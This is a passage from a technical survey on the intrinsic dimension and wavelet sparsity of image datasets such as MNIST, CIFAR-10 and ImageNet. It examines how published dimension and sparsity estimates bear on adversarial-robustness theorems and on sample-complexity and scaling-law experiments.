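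These figures are also hard to treat as measurements of a dataset, because the training images are a finite set of isolated points, which has dimension 0. A diffusion model that reproduced the training set exactly would therefore give an estimate of 0 at sufficiently low noise. Estimates are positive because the network fills in the space between the images, and different networks fill it in differently. Osada's experiment with a CIFAR-10 diffusion model fits this account. Images that the model had copied almost exactly from its training set had much lower estimates than its other images, even when the two groups had similar PNG complexity. In 99.87% of random pairs, the copied image had the lower estimate.

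### Differences between classes and resolutions

A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but a dataset need not lie on a single manifold. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2023) examines the hypothesis that images lie on several separate manifolds, which may differ in dimension.

Estimates for individual MNIST digits support some variation of this kind. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) repeated the normal-bundle analysis with a different model and a different rule for counting singular values.

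| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanczuk and colleagues | 113 | 66 | 131 | 120 | 107 | 129 | 126 | 100 | 148 | 152 |
| Kiani and colleagues | 102 | 66 | 120 | 109 | 73 | 101 | 109 | 72 | 114 | 104 |

In both studies, the digits with the lowest estimated dimensions are 1, 7 and 4, in that order. These digits consist mostly of straight strokes, so lower dimensions are plausible. The studies agree less about the other digits. For example, 9 has the highest estimate in one study and a middling one in the other.

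The results for Fashion-MNIST are harder to believe. Kiani and colleagues' estimates range from 125 for trainers to 596 for pullovers, which would be three quarters of the ambient dimension. The estimate for coats, which look much like pullovers at this resolution, is 225. The average over the ten classes is 299, compared with 170 from FLIPD. Much of the spread between classes is probably estimation error.

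If the dimension does vary between classes, an average is the wrong figure to put into a theorem whose resource requirement grows exponentially with dimension. A network that has to be robust on every class must handle the one with the highest dimension, and that class may account for nearly all of the requirement.

Resolution also changes the estimates. Kiani and colleagues shrank the images to 12 by 12 pixels and trained new diffusion models on them. KMNIST, the third dataset they used, contains handwritten Japanese characters.

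| Dataset | Estimate at 12 by 12 (d = 144) | Share of d | Estimate at 28 by 28 (d = 784) | Share of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 29.8 | 21% | 97.0 | 12% |
| KMNIST | 52.9 | 37% | 168.9 | 22% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39.8 | 28% | 299.1 | 38% |

For MNIST and KMNIST, the estimate grows more slowly than the number of pixels, as the theorems on low-dimensional data would require. For Fashion-MNIST it grows faster. The estimate at least triples for all three datasets, whereas the nearest-neighbour estimates of Haldar and colleagues for ImageNet photographs barely changed with resolution. The datasets differ, and the methods also detect variations of different sizes. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which removes small, fine variations that a diffusion model at low noise can detect. Nearest-neighbour estimates respond mostly to large differences between images.

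### Dimension at the scale of an attack

A doughnut's surface is two-dimensional up close, but from far enough away the doughnut looks like a thin ring, which has one dimension. Kamkari and colleagues reproduced this effect with the dimension estimator FLIPD, whose estimate for points on such a surface was 2 at low noise and settled at 1 at higher noise.

For Gaussian data, the FLIPD formula shows exactly how the count depends on the noise level. At the centre of the distribution, the estimate is

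Σ_i s_i² / (s_i² + σ²),

where s_i is the standard deviation of the data in direction i. A direction counts almost fully if the data vary in it by much more than σ, as one half if the two are equal, and hardly at all if the data vary by much less. In one test, Kamkari and colleagues used ten directions, three with a standard deviation of 0.01, three with 1 and four with about 32. The estimate was 7 at low noise and 4 when σ was about 6.

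Sensor noise gives photographs as many dimensions as they have pixel values, and the same formula shows at which scales this noise affects the estimate. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a small photograph contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 2/255, on a scale from 0 to 1. This noise adds about 1,170 to the estimated dimension at σ = 0.01, about 19 at σ = 0.1, and less than 1 at σ = 0.5.

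Noise may also have inflated some published estimates. Font-Quer Roset, Mohan and Scaife (2025), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models*, applied the normal-bundle method to radio-telescope images of galaxies. Their estimates were much higher than the nearest-neighbour estimates, which ranged from 8 to 40 for different groups of images, and higher than diffusion-based estimates for MNIST. They suggest image noise as a possible reason, but they found no strong relationship between an image's estimated dimension and its signal-to-noise ratio, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

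For robustness, the relevant scale is the perturbation budget ε. An ℓ2 attacker can move an image by ε in a single direction. If images vary in that direction by much less than ε, the attack pushes the image far outside its normal range, much as if the direction pointed off the data manifold. The relevant dimension is therefore roughly the number of directions in which images vary by at least ε, or the FLIPD estimate with σ close to ε.

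Nearest neighbours in CIFAR-10 are much too far apart for this. Pope and colleagues added noise to the images in 256 directions, and the effect on their dimension estimates gives a rough idea of the distances. If the noise values are uniform between 0 and 1, they add about 43 to the squared distance between any two images. This brings the ratios between neighbour distances closer to 1, which multiplies the estimated dimension by about 1 + 43/T², where T is the original distance to the neighbours. The estimate rose from about 13 to 20 with three neighbours and from about 21 to 28 with five, which implies that T is about 9 and 11 respectively, roughly twenty times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If k is 26, bringing neighbours within 0.5 of each other would take about 20^26, or 10^34, times as many images.

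The distance between neighbours combines variation in many directions, so it is fairer to compare the budget with the variation in each direction. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of k directions has a typical length of σ√k. By this conversion, both neighbour distances correspond to a σ of about 2.5, which is still five times the ℓ2 budget and exceeds 1.74, the greatest ℓ2 length that the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. Nearest-neighbour estimates for CIFAR-10 therefore probably miss some directions that matter at the scale of an attack.

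The diffusion-based estimates for MNIST have the opposite problem. The settings that Kamkari and colleagues give imply that the noise at the knee of the FLIPD curve had a standard deviation of about 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of the standard deviation of the pixel values. In their sparsity experiments, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues used attacks that changed each MNIST pixel by up to 0.2, which allows an ℓ2 length of up to 5.6. The estimate of 130 therefore includes many directions in which the digits vary far less than such an attack can move them. The dimension relevant to these attacks is probably well below 130.

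### What the disagreement would cost

The choice between these figures matters most when the number of training examples needed grows exponentially with dimension. Kiani and colleagues note that for nearly every image on a surface of dimension k to lie within distance r of some training example, the number of examples must be roughly proportional to the surface's volume divided by r^k. Halving r multiplies that number by 2^k.

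Suppose robust learning took exactly 2^k examples. At k = 13, the nearest-neighbour figure for MNIST, that would be about 8,000 examples, well within MNIST's 60,000 training images. At k = 43, the highest nearest-neighbour estimate for ImageNet, it would be about 9 trillion, or seven million times ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. At k = 152, the highest diffusion-based estimate for an MNIST digit, it would be about 6 × 10^45, more than any dataset could contain.

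The base of 2 is arbitrary, though, and the theorems do not specify their constants. With a base of 1.1, robust learning would require about 60 examples at k = 43 and 2 million at k = 152. An accurate measurement of dimension would therefore not be enough to tell whether a dataset is large enough for robust learning.

The disagreement matters much less where the theory does not depend exponentially on dimension. In the example based on Javanmard and Mehrabi's model, with MNIST-sized images and a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1, the best classifier's robust error is 3.1% if k is 13 and 5.9% if k is 152.

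## How sparse images are in wavelets and in learned bases

Photographs are compressible, or nearly sparse, in wavelet bases, so a small share of the coefficients usually reproduces most of an image. But some of the theorems require exact K-sparsity, which photographs lack, and the part of an image that these coefficients leave out can be as large as an adversarial perturbation.

### The Haar transform of eight pixels

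The simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, has a constant value on its left half and the opposite value on its right half. A Haar basis contains copies of it at many positions and several widths.

A row of eight pixels with one edge might have the values 2, 2, 2, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10. The Haar transform first replaces each pair of neighbours with their average and half their difference. The averages are 2, 6, 10 and 10, and the half-differences are 0, 4, 0 and 0. The same step on the four averages gives averages of 4 and 10 and half-differences of 2 and 0. A last step gives an average of 7 and a half-difference of 3. The row is now one average and seven half-differences, only three of which are nonzero.

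To get coefficients for patterns of length 1, multiply each number by the square root of the number of pixels its pattern covers. The average becomes 7√8 = 19.8, and the half-differences become 3√8 = 8.5, 2√4 = 4.0 and 4√2 = 5.7. The squares of these four coefficients add up to 512, as do the squares of the eight pixel values.

Keeping only the K largest coefficients gives the best K-term approximation. In an orthonormal basis, its squared ℓ2 error is the sum of the squares of the dropped coefficients. Setting K = 3 in the example drops the coefficient of 4.0 and changes the row to 4, 4, 0, 8, 10, 10, 10, 10, which is at an ℓ2 distance of 4 from the original.

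An edge affects at most one Haar wavelet of each width, so a row of 1,024 pixels with one edge has at most 11 nonzero coefficients. Images need three wavelets at each position and width, one each for horizontal, vertical and diagonal changes in brightness.

### Edges, smooth areas and texture

An edge in an image is a curve. Each time the wavelets' width halves, the curve crosses about twice as many of them, and their coefficients are about half as large. The nth largest coefficient is therefore roughly proportional to 1/n. *Shearlets and Optimally Sparse Approximations* (2011) uses this kind of count to show that the squared error of the best K-term approximation falls like 1/K, so halving the ℓ2 error takes four times as many coefficients.

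In smooth areas, the coefficients shrink faster as the wavelets narrow. *Haar Wavelets, Gradients and Approximate TV Regularization* (2022) shows that halving the width of horizontal and vertical Haar wavelets reduces their coefficients only about fourfold, however smooth the image is. Each halving also quadruples the number of wavelets that a smooth gradient involves, so its sorted coefficients again fall like 1/n. Other wavelets give zero for any steady gradient, so smooth areas contribute fewer large coefficients and the edges determine how fast the sorted coefficients fall.

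Texture such as grass or fur changes brightness almost everywhere, so many narrow wavelets have coefficients of similar size, and none can be dropped without adding significant error. In the extreme case of random Gaussian noise, keeping the largest tenth of the coefficients still leaves an error whose norm is about 75% of the image's norm.

If the nth largest coefficient falls like n^(−γ), with γ above 1/2, the ℓ2 error from keeping only the K largest coefficients falls like K^(−(γ − 1/2)). DeVore, Jawerth and Lucier, in *Data Compression Using Wavelets*, relate such rates to smoothness. Roughly, the error falls like K^(−α/2) if and only if the image has α derivatives, in a generalised sense that allows edges and fractional values of α. Equating the two rates gives γ = (1 + α)/2.

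### What photographs need

In the late 1980s, the vision scientists David Field and John Daugman found that most responses of wavelet-like filters to photographs are close to zero, while a few are very large. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) describes the distribution of these responses as having a sharp peak at zero and much longer tails than a Gaussian.

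A sharply peaked coefficient distribution makes images compressible only if its tails are also heavier than those of a Laplace distribution. *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics* (Gribonval, Cevher and Davies, 2011) shows that independent draws from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and fairly long tails, are incompressible. By the paper's formula, keeping the largest tenth of the draws leaves a relative ℓ2 error of 64%, not much better than for Gaussian noise.

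Gribonval and colleagues matched the sorted coefficients of patches of photographs from the Berkeley image database with a distribution whose tails are heavy enough to make images compressible. This distribution implies an exponent γ of about 0.6. A distribution with lighter tails, which would make images incompressible, also fitted patches of 8 by 8 pixels well, but it fitted worse as the patches grew. Small images are therefore a poor guide to how compressible large ones are, and large images are probably a poor guide to small ones.

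*Analysis of Low Bit Rate Image Transform Coding* (Mallat and Falzon, 1998) found exponents near 1 for most natural images, as the edge calculation predicts. The exponent was lower for a close-up of a mandrill, which has irregular fur. In *Nonlinear Wavelet Image Processing* (Chambolle, DeVore and colleagues, 1998), the error curves for 24 Kodak photographs of natural scenes give exponents between 0.72 and 0.87.

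| Images | Exponent γ | Increase in K needed to halve the ℓ2 error |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth areas separated by edges (theory) | 1 | 4 times |
| Most natural images in Mallat and Falzon's analysis | about 1 | about 4 times |
| 24 Kodak photographs | 0.72 to 0.87 | 24 to 6 times |
| Berkeley patches | about 0.6 | about 1,000 times |

The last figure assumes that the power law continues indefinitely, which it cannot do in a finite image. DeVore and colleagues found a similar spread using mean absolute error. Halving this error would take about 10 times as many coefficients for a standard test portrait and about 90 times for an aerial view of an airport.

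The Kodak photographs have about 6.3 million pixels each. Chambolle and colleagues' fitted curves imply that keeping between about 500 and 90,000 coefficients, or 0.01% to 1.5%, reduces the root-mean-square error to 8 grey levels out of 255. An error of this size has the same ℓ2 length as a change of 8/255 in every pixel value, which is the largest perturbation that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. Photographs this large can therefore lose 98% or more of their coefficients before the error exceeds that length.

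A section of a fingerprint image with 512 by 512 pixels took a much larger share.

| Coefficients kept | Share of all coefficients | Root-mean-square error, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 8,262 | 3.2% | 14.3 |
| 17,215 | 6.6% | 9.6 |
| 33,952 | 13.0% | 6.2 |
| 66,057 | 25.2% | 3.8 |
| 111,957 | 42.7% | 2.2 |
| 162,159 | 61.9% | 1.2 |

Interpolation between these values puts the error at 8 grey levels with about 9% of the coefficients. Yet the error falls faster for the fingerprint than for any of the photographs, with γ about 1.3. The fingerprint has no sharp edges, but its many ridges make the error start high, so a large γ does not guarantee a small K.

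*Sparse Approximation, List Decoding, and Uncertainty Principles* (2014) gives another example using wavelet packets, a larger family of patterns from which an algorithm can choose a basis to suit each image. At most 20% of the coefficients reproduced the test image to within 1% relative error.

None of these shares applies directly to CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. According to *On the absence of the RIP in real-world applications of compressed sensing* (2014), the largest wavelet coefficients of natural images belong to the widest wavelets, and the share of significant coefficients drops rapidly as the wavelets narrow. Much of the sparsity of large photographs comes from the narrow wavelets. A CIFAR-10 image has only five wavelet widths, so it lacks most of the levels at which nearly all coefficients are negligible.

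### Dictionaries learned from images

Rubinstein, Bruckstein and Elad, in *Dictionaries for Sparse Representation Modeling*, distinguish dictionaries built from a mathematical model, such as wavelets, from those learned from examples. Learning a dictionary requires more than correlations between pairs of pixels. Random images with the same pairwise correlations as photographs contain no edges. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, argue that such correlations do not capture many important forms of image structure.

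In work from the same year, Olshausen and Field learned patterns from hundreds of thousands of small photograph patches, as Simoncelli and Olshausen describe. They started with random patterns and adjusted them so that as many coefficients as possible were zero, while limiting the average squared error of the reconstructed patches. The patterns became short, oriented bars and edges of various sizes, much like wavelets.

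*K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) introduced an algorithm that alternates between two steps. The first holds the dictionary of patterns fixed and finds a sparse description of each training patch. The second updates one pattern at a time. It takes the patches that use the pattern, subtracts the contributions of all the other patterns, and uses a singular value decomposition to find the single pattern that best fits what is left, together with its new coefficients.

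The number of patterns needed to represent a patch depends on the size of the dictionary and the error allowed, and a classifier may tolerate a large error. Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019) tested this on ImageNet in *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*. Before applying a dictionary, they passed each photograph through a scattering transform, a fixed network of wavelet filters designed so that small shifts and distortions of an object have simple effects on the output. The output was a 14 by 14 grid, and they reduced the data at each position to 256 features.

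A dictionary of 2,048 patterns then described the features at each position. About 4% of the coefficients were nonzero, or about 82 per position and 16,000 per photograph. The description was crude, with a relative error of about 50%.

| Input to the same type of classifier | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Scattering features | 65.3% |
| Scattering features after three ordinary learned layers | 79.6% |
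| Features rebuilt from the sparse code | 79.3% |
| Sparse code | 81.0% |
| Output of a looser network that no longer computes a true sparse code | 83.7% |

Top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs whose class is among the classifier's five best guesses. It rose by 14 percentage points when the classifier received the rebuilt features instead of the originals, so most of what the code discarded was not helping this classifier.

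The improvement is weaker evidence for sparsity itself, because three ordinary learned layers did almost as well and loosening the sparse code raised accuracy further. Zarka and colleagues also trained the dictionary to reduce classification errors, so the labels influenced which features survived. A wavelet filter selects coefficients by size alone, without labels. ResNet-152, a much deeper network, had a top-5 accuracy of 94.1%, but we can't tell from this whether the sparse code lost information that ResNet used or the classifier was weaker.

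The learned dictionary also fits the theorems poorly. A standard condition for finding the sparsest description is that the number of patterns in use, multiplied by the largest inner product between any two patterns, must be below 1/2. Here the product was about 60, with 82 patterns in use and a largest inner product of about 0.7. The robustness guarantee of Sulam and colleagues requires any small set of patterns to be nearly perpendicular, and the two most similar patterns are only about 43 degrees apart. Zarka and colleagues' algorithm still computed accurate codes, but a robustness guarantee that assumes either condition would not apply to this dictionary.

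### What a filter discards

A filter that keeps the K largest coefficients leaves an exactly K-sparse image intact, but it removes the smaller coefficients of a compressible one. For CIFAR-10, a perturbation within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74. The filter may have to keep many coefficients so that the part it removes has an ℓ2 norm no larger than that.

The exponents measured on photographs give a rough idea of how many coefficients are needed. Suppose the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image typically differ from their average by 0.25. After subtracting the average, the image has an ℓ2 length of 0.25 × √3,072, or about 13.9. If its sorted coefficients follow a power law exactly, the required K is as follows.

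| Exponent γ | K for a remainder of 1.74 | K for a remainder of 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 (1.2%) | 405 (13%) |
| 0.75 | 680 (22%) | 2,570 (84%) |
| 0.6 | 2,170 (71%) | 2,980 (97%) |

This calculation probably overestimates K somewhat because it does not account for the similarity between the three colour channels. K also depends heavily on the exponent γ. At the ℓ∞ budget, the K/d reduction in damage that Marzi and colleagues calculated is 80-fold if γ is 1, but less than fivefold if γ is 0.75.

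Coefficients that follow a power law also vary too much in size for Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem to apply. With γ = 1 and K = 55, the largest K the theorem allows for CIFAR-10, only the five largest coefficients reach the required size of 1/√K. The rest have a combined norm one third that of the image, and they would have to count as noise in the theorem.

*Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise* (Dhaliwal and Hambrook, 2019) bounds the error of algorithms that recover an image after an attack. Its title refers to compressible signals, but its ℓ2 and ℓ∞ theorems assume exactly K-sparse images. The ℓ2 theorem bounds the distance from the recovered image to the original by 6 times the perturbation's length. This is a weaker guarantee than leaving the attacked image unchanged, since its distance from the original is just the perturbation's length.

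Their ℓ∞ guarantee is 6√K times the largest coefficient of the perturbation. If the attacker changes every pixel value by ε, the perturbation has length ε√d and its largest coefficient is at least ε. The guarantee can therefore improve on leaving the perturbation in place only if K is below d/36, which is about 85 for CIFAR-10. Of the six values in the table above, only 38 is low enough.

Sparsity gives better protection against an attacker who may change a few pixels by any amount. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas proved in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (2018) that an algorithm can then recover the K largest coefficients with an error of order √(Kt/d) times the length of the remainder, where t is the number of altered pixels. In one experiment, changing 30 pixels reduced accuracy from 88.5% to 24.8%, and recovery raised it to 83.1%. The result allows for compressible images, but the error grows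 in proportion to the remainder.

They also note that no algorithm can generally achieve such recovery when the attacker may change every pixel slightly, because the perturbation can itself be sparse. For example, an attacker on CIFAR-10 could brighten the left half of an image by 8/255 and darken the right half by the same amount. This perturbation is a single Haar wavelet in each colour channel, with a coefficient of 1.0. In the example with γ = 1 and K = 38, the filter keeps coefficients down to about 0.28, so the perturbation passes through.

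### Small details that determine the class

Selecting coefficients by size can also remove details that identify the class. Suppose two kinds of animal in CIFAR-10 images differ only in a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, which is 0.3 brighter in one of them in all three channels. The difference has an ℓ2 length of 0.3 × √27, or 1.56. This is less than 1.74, so a filter chosen to match the ℓ∞ budget could remove it entirely. An ℓ∞ attacker, who can change each value by at most 8/255, could remove only about a tenth of it.

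A network can adapt to some of this loss if it trains on filtered images. Bafna and colleagues trained networks on images rebuilt from their largest coefficients in the discrete cosine transform, which describes images as sums of waves. This reduced accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on MNIST and less than 2.5 points on Fashion-MNIST. The larger drop on Fashion-MNIST may be because some clothing classes differ in finer details, whereas digits are mostly thick strokes.

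The choice of norm also affects which details compression keeps. DeVore and colleagues compressed the same portrait twice, each time to about 4,500 coefficients, choosing them once to reduce ℓ2 error and once to reduce mean absolute error. They found that the two versions kept different features, and they thought the second looked better. Coefficients that contribute little to the ℓ2 length may therefore still affect how an image looks to a viewer or how a classifier labels it.

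### Many planes instead of one surface

K-sparse images lie on many different planes, one for each choice of K patterns, rather than on a single smooth surface. With 784 patterns, there are about 3 × 10^45 ways to choose 24. The sum of two images from different planes may need 48 patterns, so it usually lies on none of these planes. Compressible images lie close to the planes but not on them.

This structure is much more flexible than the flat subspace that Melamed and colleagues assumed. *Shearlets and Optimally Sparse Approximations* shows that, for an image with an edge, the squared error falls like 1/K if the K wavelets are chosen for that image, but only like 1/√K if the same K wavelets are used for every image. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 1% takes about 100 wavelets in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

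If images used all combinations of 24 patterns equally often, almost every MNIST image would be the only one on its plane. A nearest-neighbour estimator would then compare images from different planes, so it could not measure the 24 directions within any one plane.

Real images contain far fewer combinations. The widest wavelets almost always have large coefficients, and Simoncelli and Olshausen report that a large response from one filter makes large responses from nearby filters more likely. They attribute part of this to objects hiding one another, which a sum of independent patterns cannot represent.

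The number of nonzero coefficients can also greatly exceed the intrinsic dimension. A row of 1,024 pixels with one edge can have 11 nonzero Haar coefficients, but three numbers describe it: the brightness on each side and the position of the edge. As the edge moves, different wavelets become active and their coefficients change together. The set of all such rows is therefore three-dimensional but passes through many different coordinate subspaces.

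For photographs too, measured values of K are larger than the measured dimension, although both depend on how much detail is counted. At the ℓ∞ budget, the power-law calculation for CIFAR-10 gives a K between 38 and 2,170, compared with a nearest-neighbour dimension of at most 26. For ImageNet, Zarka and colleagues used about 16,000 nonzero coefficients per photograph, while the highest nearest-neighbour estimate is 43. These dimension estimates are probably too low, which explains some of the gap.

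On MNIST, the filters that preserved accuracy kept 2% to 3.5% of the coefficients, or about 16 to 27. That count is close to the nearest-neighbour estimate of 13 and well below the diffusion-based estimates of about 100 or more. It does not contradict the higher estimates, because that many coefficients are enough to recognise a digit but not to reproduce it exactly.

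## Experiments on whether lower dimension makes learning easier

Images with fewer directions of variation seem to take fewer examples to learn. Pope and colleagues found this with generated images of dogs, real photographs, noisy photographs and printed letters. Later studies suggest that the effect depends on how complicated the boundary between the classes is. Almost all of these experiments measured ordinary accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about robustness.

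### Generated dogs

Pope and colleagues used the image generator BigGAN to make pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles. They built four datasets of 32 by 32 pixel images, letting 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the generator's inputs vary. They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on increasingly large sets of these images, each time until it fitted the whole training set, and measured its error on 1,700 test images. The network needed more training images to reach a given test error when more inputs varied.

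The number of free inputs is only an upper limit on intrinsic dimension. Freeing more inputs also makes the pictures of each breed more varied, without necessarily moving the two breeds further apart. If every input adds the same amount of variation, going from 16 to 128 inputs multiplies the typical distance between two pictures of the same breed by √8, or about 2.8. A larger spread relative to the distance between the breeds could make them harder to tell apart, whatever the intrinsic dimension.

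In a second experiment, all 128 inputs varied and the image size ranged from 16 to 256 pixels a side, raising the ambient dimension from 768 to 196,608. The number of training images needed hardly changed. Pope and colleagues concluded that intrinsic dimension matters for learning and ambient dimension does not.

That conclusion goes further than the test supports, because their resizing method only copies pixels to enlarge an image and drops pixels to shrink it. A larger version therefore contains no new detail, whereas real photographs gain fine detail at higher resolution. If every pixel becomes a block of identical copies, all distances between images grow by the same factor and the images vary in exactly the same ways as before. The result also may not extend to robustness, since the ImageNet networks of Haldar and colleagues became easier to fool as resolution rose.

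### Photographs, noise and letters

Pope and colleagues also trained networks on five random pairs of classes from each of MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Datasets with higher estimated dimension mostly needed more training examples. However, some of the learning curves crossed when training sets were small, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer together than expected from their estimated dimensions of about 12 and 16.

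These datasets differ in much more than dimension. Pope and colleagues list a best published accuracy of 99.37% on the whole of CIFAR-10 and 93.51% on the whole of CIFAR-100, although CIFAR-100 has a slightly lower estimated dimension. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images of each.

Altering a single dataset avoids this problem. Pope and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 in increasing numbers of directions, and the number of examples needed mostly rose with the estimated dimension. But the noise also obscures the images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the variances of the 3,072 values add up to 192. Noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 adds 21 to this total in 256 directions and 213 in 2,560, so the strongest noise has more total variance than the images. A fairer test of dimension would spread the noise over more directions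 while keeping its total variance fixed.

The experiment with the FONTS letters has the cleanest design of the four. Each transformation, such as rotation or scaling, adds a direction of variation without covering the letter with noise. Each added transformation generally increased the number of examples needed. Even in this design, a transformation's range also matters. Rotations of up to 1 degree and rotations of up to 90 degrees both add one dimension, but the larger range takes far more examples to cover and can turn an N into a Z.

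### Tangled classes

Intrinsic dimension may affect learning only when the classes are hard to separate. In *The Effect of Manifold Entanglement and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Learning*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022) varied intrinsic dimension and class entanglement independently. They define entanglement as the number of connected flat pieces needed to build a boundary between two classes. It is lowest when a single straight line can separate the classes, while two interlocking spirals need many line segments.

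Kienitz and colleagues generated pairs of spirals at five degrees of winding. They added up to ten coordinates with random values unrelated to the class, which raise the intrinsic dimension, and up to ten that were always zero, which raise only the ambient dimension. They counted the training examples that a fully connected network needed to reach a fixed test accuracy and fitted a linear regression to the 605 results.

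| Winding of the spirals | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra examples per added intrinsic dimension | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 15.8 | 32.9 |

The first three figures are not statistically distinguishable from zero, and neither is the effect of ambient dimension. Even for the tightest spirals, the fitted number of examples rises only from about 20 in one dimension to about 350 in eleven, whereas doubling with each added dimension would increase it about a thousandfold.

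Kienitz and colleagues conclude that entanglement matters far more than dimension, but comparing the effects per unit exaggerates the difference. In their simplest regression, one unit of winding adds 168 examples and one dimension adds 10. Winding varied by only one unit, whereas dimension varied by ten, so the effects over the ranges tested are about 168 and 101 examples. In a second set of experiments, with a staircase-shaped boundary, the corresponding effects are about 109 and 62.

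Kienitz and colleagues found a similar pattern in photographs. To tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a convolutional network needed about 9% of the available training images, and adding 150 dimensions of noise raised this by roughly 4.5 percentage points. To tell 8s from 9s in SVHN, the network needed about 8%, and the noise raised this by a similar amount. They then reduced the entanglement by removing the 90% of images that appeared to lie nearest the class boundary and replacing them with noisy copies of images further from it. After this, added dimensions had no significant effect. But the replacement also made the dataset less varied, so the change may not be due to entanglement alone.

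MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 rank in the same order by estimated dimension and by entanglement, so Pope and colleagues' comparison of real class pairs cannot separate the two explanations.

### Medical and natural images

In *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) compared four natural image datasets with seven medical datasets of X-rays, MRI scans and CT scans. They trained six convolutional networks to tell two classes apart on 500 to 1,750 images. Within each group of datasets, the loss on test images usually rose with estimated dimension. The rise was steeper for medical images, and networks did much worse on them than on natural images at a similar dimension and training set size.

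Konz and Mazurowski attribute part of this difference to label sharpness, a measure of how similar two images can be and still have different labels. They took 1,000 images from each dataset, found the closest pair with different labels and divided 1 by the distance between them. The result was typically about 2.5 × 10^−4 for medical datasets and 1 × 10^−4 for natural ones, so the distance is about 2.5 times as large in natural datasets. This is plausible because a small tumour can change a scan's label while changing very few of its pixels.

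In their formula, the test loss is at most proportional to

K × n^(−1/k),

where K is the label sharpness, n the number of training images and k the intrinsic dimension. A larger K multiplies the loss by the same factor at every dimension. It could therefore explain why medical losses are higher, but not why they rise more steeply on the logarithmic scale that Konz and Mazurowski use. They acknowledge that other differences between the two kinds of image may contribute.

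### The rate at which error falls

The distance from a test image to the nearest training image shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/k). If a network fits its training images exactly, and neither its output nor the true label changes too quickly, its loss on the test image is at most proportional to that distance. Konz and Mazurowski credit this result to Bahri and colleagues. If k is 15, going from 500 to 1,750 training images lowers the bound by only 8%.

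Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived a similar law for the number of weights in a network when data are plentiful. Suppose a network divides a k-dimensional region into small cubes of side s and fits a separate linear function in each. It needs about s^(−k) cubes, so the number of weights P grows in the same proportion. The error of a linear fit to a smooth target is proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴. The loss therefore falls as P^(−4/k), and halving it takes 2^(k/4) times as many weights, which is about 10 times as many if k is 13, 90 times if k is 26 and 1,700 times if k is 43.

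Sharma and Kaplan measure the intrinsic dimension k in the activations of a network's last hidden layer instead of in the pixels, because a classifier can discard variation that does not affect the label. Konz and Mazurowski found that estimates were usually lower for the last layer than for the images. Using pixel-based estimates in the scaling law would then make learning look harder than it is.

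The law fitted well when Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks with 2 to 19 inputs. It fitted less well for GPT-type language models, where the measured rate implied a dimension of about 53 but the estimated dimension was at least 90. Sharma and Kaplan expected some gaps like this, because the law sets a minimum speed and loss can fall faster when the task has a simple structure. For example, if a task splits into ten independent parts with 3 dimensions each, a network can learn the parts separately, so the rate depends on 3 dimensions instead of 30.

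Recent tests also mostly support treating the dimension-based rate as a lower bound on how fast error falls, not as an exact prediction. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) trains networks to approximate functions from particle physics whose number of independent variables is known, and the networks' error fell faster than the dimension-based rate. For language models, *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) argues that measured rates satisfy the bound. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reports somewhat different exponents for varying the model size and varying the amount of data.

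A good power-law fit does not show that dimension determines the rate. *Fast k-means Seeding Under The Manifold Hypothesis* tests a similar prediction for clustering error, and power laws explain about 95% or more of the variation in its measurements. But *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) obtains power laws from two statistical properties of text, without any data manifold. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) examines networks that learn addition modulo a fixed number, where intrinsic dimension is undefined. An estimator can still return a plausible value in that setting. The fitted exponent also varies by about half as the modulus changes, which the usual derivation does not predict. None of these recent tests trains an image classifier.

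### A one-dimensional dataset that is hard to learn

Low dimension does not guarantee that a practical algorithm can learn from the data. Kiani and colleagues proved that learning can take exponentially many steps even when all the data lie on a smooth one-dimensional curve.

Their condition on curvature uses the reach of a surface, which is the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the surface has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach equals its radius, and a curve with two strands running side by side has a reach of at most half the gap between them. A large reach therefore rules out both sharp bends and strands that pass close together.

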